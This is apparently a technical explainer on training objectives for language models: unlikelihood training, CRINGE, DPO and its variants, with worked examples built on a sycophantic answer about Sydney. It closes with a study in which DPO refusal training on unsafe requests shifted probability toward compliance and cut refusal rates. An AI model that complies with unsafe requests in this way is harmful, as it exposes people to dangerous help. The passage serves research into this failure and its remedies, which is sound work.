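Penalizing every token in a contradictory or sycophantic reply also penalizes its many harmless words, especially the most predictable ones. In the flattering answer about Sydney, for example, a model might give "House" a probability of 99% after "Opera". The penalty would lower the score of "House" by 0.99, but would lower the score of a mistaken word with a probability of 5% by only 0.05.

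Training on the corrected target doesn't fully repair this. The good and bad answers about Sydney both open with "Great choice!". If q is the probability of "choice" after "Great", training on both answers with α = 1 contributes

−log q − log(1 − q)

This sum is lowest when q is 50%, so training on the pair pushes the model's probability for an ordinary phrase toward 50%. A loss based on the difference between the two log-probabilities would not change q, because the shared words cancel. Reducing α helps because the minimum is at q = 1/(1 + α), which is 99% for α = 0.01, but it also weakens the penalty on the actual mistake.

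An experiment by Welleck and colleagues suggests that it matters which words are penalised. They penalised random words from the model's continuations instead of repeated ones. Penalising 10% of the words cut duplicates from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they targeted repeats. Penalising 90% left duplicates at 43.4% and halved the number of different words in the continuations, from 10,600 to 5,300. These figures are for a model that always picks the most likely next word. With beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once, penalising 90% reduced duplicates from 49.5% to 23.1%.

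Recent methods penalise fewer tokens. *Pivot-SD* applies the penalty only at selected positions, because failed solutions often contain valid syntax and correct algebra. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* describes training a model to translate sentences into a formal language. At each position, a grammar checker examines the 32 most likely next tokens, and the loss penalises only those that would break the grammar's rules.

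No such checker exists for sycophancy, so a person or another model would have to mark the sycophantic words, perhaps by comparing the bad answer with a minimal revision of it.

### Contrasting the negative with another token

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, changed what the negative competes against. Unlikelihood training lowers a negative token relative to the whole vocabulary. CRINGE pairs it with one token drawn from those the model currently ranks highest, leaving out the negative itself. If s− is the score of the negative and s+ is the score of the drawn token, the loss is

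log(1 + exp(s− − s+))

A gradient step lowers the negative's score, s−, and raises its competitor's score, s+, by the same amount, σ(s− − s+), without changing any other score. This amount becomes small once s− is well below s+. The model still trains on good answers with the usual SFT loss.

In the example above, with Sydney at 60%, Melbourne at 30% and Canberra at 10%, CRINGE would choose Melbourne as the competitor three times out of four. It would then lower Sydney's score by 0.67 and raise Melbourne's by the same amount. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model good enough to supply reasonable alternatives. A model that is usually wrong about capitals would often learn to replace one mistake with another.

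"The CRINGE Loss: Learning What Language Not to Model" compares the CRINGE loss with unlikelihood training on a chatbot with 400 million parameters. A classifier judged whether the chatbot replied safely to toxic messages. The starting model did so 59.4% of the time, the unlikelihood-trained model 86.7% and the CRINGE model 94.5%. In a similar test of consistency, the classifier accepted 79.3%, 92.3% and 95.3% of their replies, respectively. Neither method reduced the word overlap between the chatbot's replies and human ones in ordinary conversation.

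Adolphs and colleagues also repeated the process by having the trained model write new replies, labelling them as good or bad with a classifier, and training on those as well. Safe replies rose to 99.9%, although the same classifier labelled the new training data and scored the test. The replies also improved when scored by a separate toxicity detector.

CRINGE's advantage was much smaller on a broader task, in which users had marked a larger chatbot's replies as good or bad. Overlap with human replies was 17.8 out of 100 for CRINGE, 17.5 for unlikelihood training and 14.9 for the original chatbot. The users complained about many different faults, so this task is closer to general alignment data than the safety test is.

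### A comparison from 2026

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, compares unlikelihood training with SFT and DPO on a more recent model. The task is answering questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is correct. Among cases where the eight models in the study had correctly answered the question without "not", they repeated that answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time.

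The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of plain and negated questions. SFT used a target answer borrowed from another question of the same kind, such as a different capital. DPO used the borrowed answer as y+ and the original answer as y−. Unlikelihood training only penalised the original answer, with a weight of 0.01 and no corrected target. It therefore differed from the full objective that Welleck and colleagues proposed.

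The study also introduces a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which sets a target for the whole probability distribution. It starts from the untrained model's scores for the first token of the answer to the plain question, z_plain, and to the negated question, z_neg, and exaggerates the difference between them:

z_target = z_plain + β(z_neg − z_plain)

The factor β ranges from 1 to 20. ALiT uses the smallest value at which some other token beats the original answer by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence in that answer. The model then learns to match the resulting probabilities. All four methods also included a term that discouraged changes to answers to plain questions.

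The table gives the results as percentages. The first three columns of figures cover held-out questions from the dataset used for training. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that were still of the right type, such as a city. Diversity is 100% minus the share taken by the most common answer within each type. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

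| Method | Answer changed | Right kind | Diversity | MMLU-Pro | HellaSwag | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58 | 100 | 91 | 58.25 | 83.78 | 89.92 | 80.22 |
| SFT | 97 | 100 | 8 | 56.06 | 82.95 | 88.86 | 80.04 |
| Unlikelihood | 100 | 54 | 75 | 57.46 | 83.23 | 89.61 | 81.52 |
| DPO | 100 | 43 | 74 | 56.53 | 83.42 | 89.08 | 80.41 |
| ALiT | 97 | 100 | 87 | 57.65 | 83.44 | 89.23 | 80.41 |

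Unlikelihood training almost always removed the original answer, but nearly half of the replacements were the wrong kind of thing. The gradient on the scores doesn't predict this by itself, because it raises the other tokens in proportion to their current probability, and nearly all of the model's alternatives were of the right kind before training. The failures probably built up over many updates, through parameters that different answers share.

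The lack of a corrected target can't be the whole explanation either, because DPO had one and produced the wrong kind of answer more often. On questions from five other datasets, 58% of the changed answers were of the right kind after unlikelihood training, 53% after DPO, and 98% after ALiT.

SFT's answers were always of the right kind, but in each category about 92% of them were the same answer. Repeating one answer fails when the question rules it out. In those cases, SFT reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%.

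General capability fell only slightly. The average score over the four tests fell by 0.09 points with unlikelihood training, 0.36 with ALiT, 0.68 with DPO and 1.06 with SFT. Unlikelihood training lost 0.79 points on MMLU-Pro but gained 1.30 on IFEval. However, its penalty had a weight of only 0.01, while the term that preserved the answers to plain questions had a weight of 4, so a heavier penalty might reduce capability more.

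## Objectives that compare the two answers

Unlikelihood training penalises a bad answer according to that answer's own probability, whatever the probability of the correction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) scores the two answers together. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

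maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second term contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those same answers and grows as the model moves away from the reference. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

For any reward, a standard result gives the model that does best on this goal:

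π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other answer are e, or about 2.7, times what they were under the reference model.

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

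r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model in training can then serve as its own reward model, with an implicit reward of

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and the loss for a preference pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

Training needs no separate reward model and no fresh samples. The reference is normally the SFT model that generated the answers in the pairs. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred answers and use the resulting model as the reference.

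### A fixed gap and free levels

A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(r(x, y−) − r(x, y+)) · [∇ log π(y+ | x) − ∇ log π(y− | x)]

The first gradient in the brackets raises the probability of y+ and the second lowers that of y−. Both are weighted by σ(r(x, y−) − r(x, y+)), which is 0.5 before training, when both implicit rewards are zero. The weight approaches 1 when the implicit reward of y− is far above that of y+, and 0 when it is far below. The baseline that produced summaries full of the word "when" had no such weight.

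Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has already been trained a little. The correction about Canberra has a log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), of +2, so it is 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The flattering answer has a log-ratio of −3, so it is a twentieth as likely. The rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378.

If the log-ratios are instead −8 and −13, the rewards are −0.8 and −1.3. The margin is still 0.5, so the loss and the weight are unchanged. But the correction is now about 3,000 times less likely than it was before training. The other answer has also lost probability, and answers outside the pair have gained it. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

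A positive margin also doesn't guarantee that the correction will be more likely than the flattery, because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model. If the reference model gave the correction a log-probability of −150 and the flattery −100, log-ratios of +2 and −3 would bring them to −148 and −103, leaving the flattery vastly more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed this on held-out CLAIR pairs, where the margins were positive after training but Llama's drafts remained more likely than the revisions.

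### Telling good samples from bad ones

DPO can also be derived from noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical method that trains a classifier to tell real samples from artificial noise. A perfect classifier shows how much more likely each sample is under the real distribution than under the noise. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) took the reference model as the source of noise and the ideal model π* as the source of real samples, and built two losses on this basis, InfoNCA and NCA.

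InfoNCA is for datasets in which each prompt has K answers with numerical ratings R. The classification problem is to pick out the one answer that came from π*, and the ratings determine how probable each candidate is:

L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i w_i log[exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)], where w_i = exp(R_i/α) / Σ_j exp(R_j/α)

Here r_i is the same implicit reward as in DPO. With α = 1, answers rated 9, 8 and 3 get weights of 73%, 27% and 0.2%. As α approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best answer, and with only two answers the loss then becomes DPO's. Adding the same constant to every r_i doesn't change the loss, so InfoNCA doesn't fix their absolute levels either.

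NCA classifies one answer at a time, as coming either from π* or from the reference model. For a preference pair, the loss is

L_NCA = −log σ(r+) − ½ log σ(−r+) − ½ log σ(−r−)

where r+ and r− are the implicit rewards of the two answers. The first term raises y+ and the second holds it back. They balance when r+ is log 2, which at β = 0.1 makes the correction 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model. The third term always lowers y−, with a force that fades as y− becomes unlikely.

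NCA gives different losses to the two cases that DPO treats alike. Its loss is 1.386 before training. Log-ratios of +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one lower it to 1.274. Log-ratios of −8 and −13, which mean that both answers have become much less likely, raise it to 1.477.

Chen, He and colleagues compared the DPO and NCA losses on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning problems. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 24.5 across eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics before this training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. The larger Mixtral 8×7B model averaged 56.3 before the training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA.

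Only the larger model had already gone through SFT on UltraInteract's preferred answers. Much of the smaller model's 11-point gain could therefore come from learning to produce the correct solutions, which SFT might also have taught it. Chen, He and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where good answers are rare and worth following closely, and suggest that DPO may suit general instruction-following better.

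Density-ratio methods start from a similar idea but need only unpaired examples of good and bad answers. They treat the reference model's output as a mixture in which a fraction α of the answers comes from a distribution of good answers, p+, and the rest from a distribution of bad ones, p−. They train the model to match p+. Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), from 2025, estimates the ratio p−/p+. This ratio has no upper limit, because p+ may give a bad answer almost no probability, and this can make training unstable.

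Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, estimate p+/π_ref instead, which cannot exceed 1/α. If T is an answer's log-ratio, their losses are

- for a good answer: (1 + α) log(1 + e^T) − T
- for a bad answer: (1 − α) log(1 + e^T)

The first loss is lowest when the good answer's probability is 1/α times its probability under the reference model. When α = 0.5, this ratio is 2, and the two losses add up to the pairwise NCA loss with β = 1. The method assumes that the fraction of good answers is the same for every prompt, though not that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

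The experiments measured win rates on length-corrected AlpacaEval. On a dataset with one labelled answer per prompt, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 17.3% when trained with the relative ratio, 15.7% with DDRO and 9.3% with KTO, another method for unpaired labels. On a second dataset, Takahashi and colleagues could also train DPO on the same answers as pairs. DPO did better than the relative ratio on Qwen 2.5 3B (12.4% against 8.8%) but worse on the 8-billion-parameter Llama (16.0% against 17.1%).

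### Changing the penalty, the reference or the labels

Most of DPO's successors, like DPO itself, use a loss that scores two answers, subtracts one score from the other and penalises the result. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) tried to reduce 33 methods to a few basic operations. The reduction failed for eight methods, including KTO, in some cases because the method doesn't compare pairs of complete answers. Ten of the other 25, including DPO, had the same underlying form. Methods with the same form rank answers in the same way, though they may behave differently during training.

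The table lists the best-known variants. In it, s+ and s− are the log-probabilities of the two answers, n+ and n− are their lengths in tokens, and h is the log-ratio of y+ minus that of y−. "SFT" is the ordinary imitation loss on a good answer, and δ, γ and λ are constants.

| Method | Loss | Reference model | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Yes | |
| SLiC | max(0, δ − (s+ − s−)) + λ·SFT | No | No push once the gap reaches δ |
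| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | Yes | A target for the gap |
| CPO | −log σ(β(s+ − s−)) + SFT | No | Imitation of y+ replaces the reference |
| ORPO | SFT − λ log σ(log odds+ − log odds−) | No | SFT and comparison in one stage |
| SimPO | −log σ(βs+/n+ − βs−/n− − γ) | No | Scores per token, with a required margin |
| KTO | Good: −σ(r − β·KL); bad: −σ(β·KL − r) | Yes | Labels on single answers |

SLiC and IPO change the shape of the penalty. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training has no natural stopping point. IPO's squared loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. In both versions of the worked example the log-ratios differ by exactly 5, so IPO would stop widening the gap there, while DPO would continue. IPO's loss depends only on the gap, so it is the same for log-ratios of −8 and −13 as for +2 and −3.

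*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that IPO's target keeps a model from memorising its training pairs and limits the influence of wrong labels. The second benefit is doubtful when the model already strongly prefers the better answer in a mislabelled pair, because IPO's push toward the wrong label grows with the distance from the target, whereas DPO's levels off.

CPO, ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model, which saves memory. They compare the answers' actual probabilities, so a good score means that y+ ranks above y− on the method's own measure. But length matters more without a reference, because every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. A 100-token answer with a log-probability of −120 scores below a 50-token answer at −70, even though its tokens are more likely on average. SimPO corrects for this by dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, which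 gives −1.2 and −1.4.

ORPO uses the odds P/(1 − P), where P is the answer's geometric-mean probability per token. Like CPO and SLiC, it includes an imitation term, which directly trains the model to keep good answers likely. *ORPO*'s title calls the method "monolithic" because it combines SFT and preference learning in a single stage, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also describes.

KTO suits data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where nobody has compared two answers to the same prompt. It uses β times the KL divergence between the model and its reference as a threshold, and pushes the implicit reward of a good answer above it and the implicit reward of a bad answer below it. Since the KL divergence is never negative, a good answer has to become more likely than it was under the reference model, while a bad answer may become more or less likely.

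Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO and 19 of its variants on Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. Li made the pairs from the model's own solutions to GSM8K's training problems, trained each variant five times, and tested it on new GSM8K problems. DPO averaged 49.8%, ORPO 53.9%, IPO 52.4%, CPO 51.4%, KTO 50.5%, and DPO with a SLiC-style penalty 49.9%. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

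With five runs per method, even ORPO's four-point lead was not statistically significant after correction, so the comparison could have missed modest real differences. Li also used default settings without tuning. SimPO's β was 0.1 and its required margin, γ, was 0.5. To meet that margin, the average log-probability per token would have to be 5 higher in y+ than in y−, making a typical token about 148 times as probable. SimPO would therefore have kept pushing hard to widen the gap on almost every pair.

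With the same settings at 7 billion parameters, SimPO instead came first, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, 81.4% for IPO, 80.2% for KTO and 76.4% for SFT. Part of the change came from formatting, since the SFT model lost 3.9 points on answers that were correct but in the wrong format. The methods' ranking at one model size is evidently a poor guide to their ranking at another.

### Choosing the direction of both answers

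Since DPO constrains only the gap, it can succeed in three ways. It can raise y+ and lower y−, raise both while raising y+ more, or lower both while lowering y− more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) so that developers could choose. Its two main versions use DPO's implicit rewards:

L_APO-zero = −σ(r+) + σ(r−)

L_APO-down = σ(r+) − σ(r+ − r−)

APO-zero pushes y+ up and y− down, each with a force that depends only on that answer's own reward, r. The force is proportional to σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is 0.25 when r is 0 and about 0.10 when r is 2 or −2. In the case with log-ratios of −8 and −13, APO-zero still pushes y+ back up, with a force of 0.21.

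APO-down pushes both answers down and widens the gap between them. Its first term lowers y+. Its second term lowers y− and raises y+, but this effect fades as the gap grows. On the first step, the two terms' effects on y+ cancel exactly, so only y− moves directly. After that, the loss pushes y+ down as long as its log-ratio has fallen less than half as far as y−'s.

The choice between APO-zero and APO-down depends on whether the preferred answers are better than what the model already writes. If a careful reviser has corrected the claim about Sydney, the model should learn to produce the correction, so APO-zero is the natural choice. If y+ is only the less sycophantic of two poor answers and the model usually writes better ones, APO-down is more suitable because it makes both poor answers less likely.

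D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses against DPO, SFT on the preferred answers, and KTO-pair, a version of KTO for preference pairs, on their four datasets built from the same prompts. The table shows the change in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MixEval-Hard score, averaged over all 18 checkpoints of each training run. The first figure in each cell is for the June 2024 questions and the second for the August 2024 questions.

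| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.9 / +1.2 | −1.6 / +0.4 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| On-policy judge | +0.6 / +2.7 | −0.5 / +1.1 | −0.9 / +2.6 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| CLAIR | −1.7 / +2.8 | +0.8 / +2.9 | −0.9 / +0.9 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| Stronger Preferred | −6.9 / −4.4 | −5.2 / +0.5 | +0.5 / +2.7 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

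The results on two of the datasets fit the theory well. In the off-policy data, models weaker than Llama wrote most of the preferred answers, and APO-down did best. In CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo had improved Llama's own answers, and APO-zero did best while APO-down made Llama much worse.

The results for the on-policy data are less clear. Its preferred answers are only slightly better than the model's average. APO-zero had the best single checkpoint on both sets of questions, but APO-down had the better average. Training on Stronger Preferred with APO-zero made the model worse, although it should have worked because GPT-4-turbo wrote every preferred answer from scratch. Only SFT helped on both sets of questions. Choosing the right direction apparently isn't enough when the pairs differ in many irrelevant ways.

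Each cell comes from a single training run, and scores usually varied by one or two points between checkpoints, so the smaller differences mean little. The June results for SFT also contain at least one error. The off-policy run's best score is lower than its average, and the on-policy and CLAIR runs have identical figures. MixEval-Hard tests knowledge and reasoning, so these scores don't show which loss best improves refusals or honesty.

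D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tried losses that handle each answer separately. On CLAIR, the original KTO averaged +1.5 and +4.1, close to APO-zero on the August questions. An unpaired version of APO-zero averaged only −1.5 and +1.1. This is surprising at first, because APO-zero's loss is already a sum of one term for each answer. Pairing may help because, when both answers are in the same update, their opposing effects on shared content largely cancel.

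On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and more like APO-down afterwards. It was not the best method on any of the four datasets. To choose a version of APO, a developer has to know whether the preferred answers are better or worse than the model's own. A real dataset may contain both kinds, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to choose the version for each pair.

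### Negatives without preference labels

Discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) takes the comparison further, to a good answer against everything else the model might say. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, motivate it with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The right and wrong answers can be identical up to the last token. SFT raises the right ending, but the wrong one may stay fairly likely. DFT needs only prompts and good answers, and its loss is

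L_DFT = −s(y+) + τ log Σ_y′ exp(s(y′)/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In the basic version, the score s is the answer's log-probability. If the constant τ is 1, the sum equals one, its logarithm is zero, and only the SFT loss remains. A smaller τ concentrates the penalty on the answers that the model currently finds most likely.

In the example where the model gives Sydney 60%, Melbourne 30% and Canberra 10%, each city can be treated as a complete answer. An SFT step of size 1 then lowers Sydney's score by 0.60 and Melbourne's by 0.30, and raises Canberra's by 0.90. DFT with τ = 0.5 lowers Sydney's by 0.78 and Melbourne's by only 0.20, and raises Canberra's by 0.98. DFT therefore puts a larger share of the penalty on Sydney, the strongest competitor, although no one has labelled it as wrong.

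Guo and colleagues estimate the sum from samples that the original model generated before training. They weight each sample to account for how likely the model was to generate it, and keep a running average for each prompt. DFT2, a version that needs fewer computing resources, divides scores by length and drops the weights. For general chat data, they prompted the model to be unhelpful when generating the samples, which made bad answers more likely.

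Mistral-7B trained on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback averaged 61.8 with SFT, 62.8 with DFT and 62.6 with DFT2 across seven tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. With the same positives and self-generated negatives as DFT, ORPO scored 62.0, KTO 59.5, DPO's loss 57.8 and SimPO 51.4. SFT followed by DPO on UltraFeedback's labelled pairs reached 63.0, about the same as DFT, which takes a single stage. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, however, DFT scored below both DPO and SimPO trained on the labelled pairs.

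The self-generated negatives had a much larger effect on TruthfulQA, one of the seven tests, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. SFT alone scored 50.0 and DFT scored 52.2. When Guo and colleagues followed SFT with DPO or SimPO on the same negatives, the scores rose to 62.2 and 66.5, respectively. But on GSM8K, a mathematics test, the score fell from 45.3 after SFT to 30.7 with DPO and 2.4 with SimPO, while DFT raised it to 48.2.

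DFT still depends on judgements about which answers are good. It discarded UltraFeedback's rejected answers, but GPT-4's ratings had determined which answers were preferred, so DFT used the results of a comparison. Its negatives were not checked, so if the model already corrects a user who is wrong about Australia's capital, DFT may penalise that correction as a bad answer.

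## Where the removed probability goes

When training makes a bad answer less likely, other answers must become more likely. The corrected answer is not always one of them, and some loss functions make it less likely too.

### Penalising an unlikely answer

Suppose a model has three possible one-token answers. It gives answer A a probability of 70%, the correct answer B 25% and the negative 5%. The table compares a gradient step of size 1 that only lowers the negative's log-probability with one that also raises B's.

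| Answer | Before | Score change, negative only | After | Score change, pair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.70 | 81% | 0 | 50% |
| B (correct) | 25% | +0.25 | 18% | +1 | 49% |
| Negative | 5% | −0.95 | 1% | −1 | 1% |

In the negative-only step, B's probability falls even though its score rises. Under the softmax, a probability increases only if its score rises by more than the logarithm of the average of exp(score change), weighted by the old probabilities. Here that threshold is 0.56. A's score rises by 0.70, which is above the threshold, but B's rises by only 0.25. The negative loses 4 percentage points and B loses 7, and A gains all 11.

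Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a softmax classifier, a gradient step against one token always lowers that token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. When another token already holds most of the probability, as is common in a trained language model, all the rest tend to fall. Ren and Sutherland call this shift toward the most likely token the squeezing effect.

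The effect is worse when the negative is unlikely, because the negative's large drop in score lowers the threshold only in proportion to its probability. If the negative had started at 50%, with A at 37% and B at 13%, the threshold would have been about −0.01 and B would have risen to 15%. If the negative had started at 0.1%, B would have fallen from 26% to 18%, even though the negative had almost no probability to lose.

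Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a classifier that had 50 possible outputs. When they penalised the most likely output, three other fairly likely outputs gained probability. When they penalised an output with a probability of about 0.001%, the most likely output gained and those three lost a lot.

With the unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p), the step against a negative with 5% probability would be a nineteenth as large, and B's probability would fall only from 25% to 24.7%.

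DPO uses the log-probability, so it lacks this protection. It gives a pair of answers less weight once the model separates them well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, argues that this often doesn't sufficiently reduce the gradient from "easy negatives", the negative answers to which the model already assigns low probability.

Ren and Sutherland trained language models with DPO on existing answers and found that every answer they tracked eventually lost probability, including the preferred answers and rewordings of them. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model each preferred answer and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position. Over eight epochs (passes through the training data), the total rose from −113 to −63 as probability became concentrated on the most likely tokens, which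 do not necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration is why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" proposes running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before applying DPO as usual, so that the negatives are no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. The paper tested this with Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Before DPO, the model with the extra SFT was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons with the model trained the ordinary way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. On-policy negatives should bring a similar benefit because they are fairly likely from the start.

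### Why a pair can still lose probability

The last two columns of the table show the effect of also raising B in the same step. The softmax terms cancel, leaving +1 for B, −1 for the negative and 0 for A. B's score rises more than any other, so its probability must increase, and in the table it nearly doubles.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) challenges the squeezing effect as an explanation of what DPO does. It proves that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, with one prompt, one-token answers and a fixed internal representation of the prompt, a paired loss can never make the preferred answer less likely, because the upward push on that answer cancels the squeeze. Ren and Sutherland accept this for answers that follow identical text, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding text differs, as it does once two longer answers have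 diverged.

Razin and colleagues gave the fall in preferred answers' probability its usual name, likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss. The DPO loss permits this. For one-token answers, though, it can happen only if the tokens' scores are linked, as they are in a language model through its shared parameters.

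A network turns the prompt and the answer so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token v has a vector of its own, W_v, called its unembedding, and its score is the inner product of the two:

z_v = W_v · h

A paired update moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. The score of every other token then changes in proportion to

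W_v · (W₊ − W₋)

In a simple example, these vectors have a single dimension, which measures agreement. "Yes" has the value 2, "No" has −2 and "Never" has −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h by −2 − (−3) = +1. This raises the score of "Yes" by 2 and lowers the scores of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires. But if the model started with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", the probability of "Yes" rises to 86%.

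A real update also changes the unembeddings themselves, which helps the preferred token, and real vectors have thousands of dimensions. The full result of Razin and colleagues is that, in addition to terms that push y+ up, its log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

W₊ · W₋ + Σ_v π(v) W_v · (W₊ − W₋)

where v runs over all the other tokens. The first part is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when tokens the model already finds likely lie in the direction of the update.

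### Training on one word

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that give a statement and ask whether the model agrees, where the answer is a single token. They ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest drop, and lists some of the tokens whose probability rose.

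| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (after a space) | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | |
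| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign when the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, such as from "Yes" to "yes". They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, as when training against "Never" teaches a model to say "Yes".

These results are hard to explain by squeezing alone, because the preferred token in every row was the most likely one before DPO, and squeezing would have raised its probability. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples or the SFT stage. But it occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example, so neither limited capacity nor conflicting examples is a necessary cause. It also occurred in base models that had skipped SFT. More examples can still make displacement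 worse. In the paper's analysis, training on a pair for one prompt can lower the probability of the preferred answer to another, even when the two pairs don't contradict each other.

### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter too. Each position in an answer has its own, and if those of the two answers point in similar directions, the push against y− also lands on y+. Razin and colleagues condense this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of y+, and H₋ the same sum for y−. Then

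CHES(y+, y−) = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of y+. The exact formula weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients turned out to be positive, so the score sets them all to 1.

To test whether CHES predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In all three models they tried, the groups fell in exactly the same order by CHES as by displacement. Preferred answers became more likely in the lowest-scoring group and much less likely in the highest. Neither edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, nor the similarity of the two answers' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

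The raw score tends to be higher for longer rejected answers, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly all have positive inner products with one another and a longer answer adds more of these positive terms. To filter data, Razin and colleagues replace each sum with an average over positions.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In a more practical experiment, Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and tried to make them refuse more. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals and used a reward model, PairRM, to break ties. They then ran DPO on the pairs.

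Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because nothing in the data rewarded compliance.

For more than 70% of the requests, both sampled answers were refusals. The model was therefore learning to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had learned to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability moved to compliant answers. Random tie-breaking gave similar results, so the choice of tie-breaker wasn't the cause. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals.

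They compared three ways of preventing it:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate.
- Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did.
- Training on answers from a varied set of models, which people had labelled, caused no displacement and no loss of refusals.

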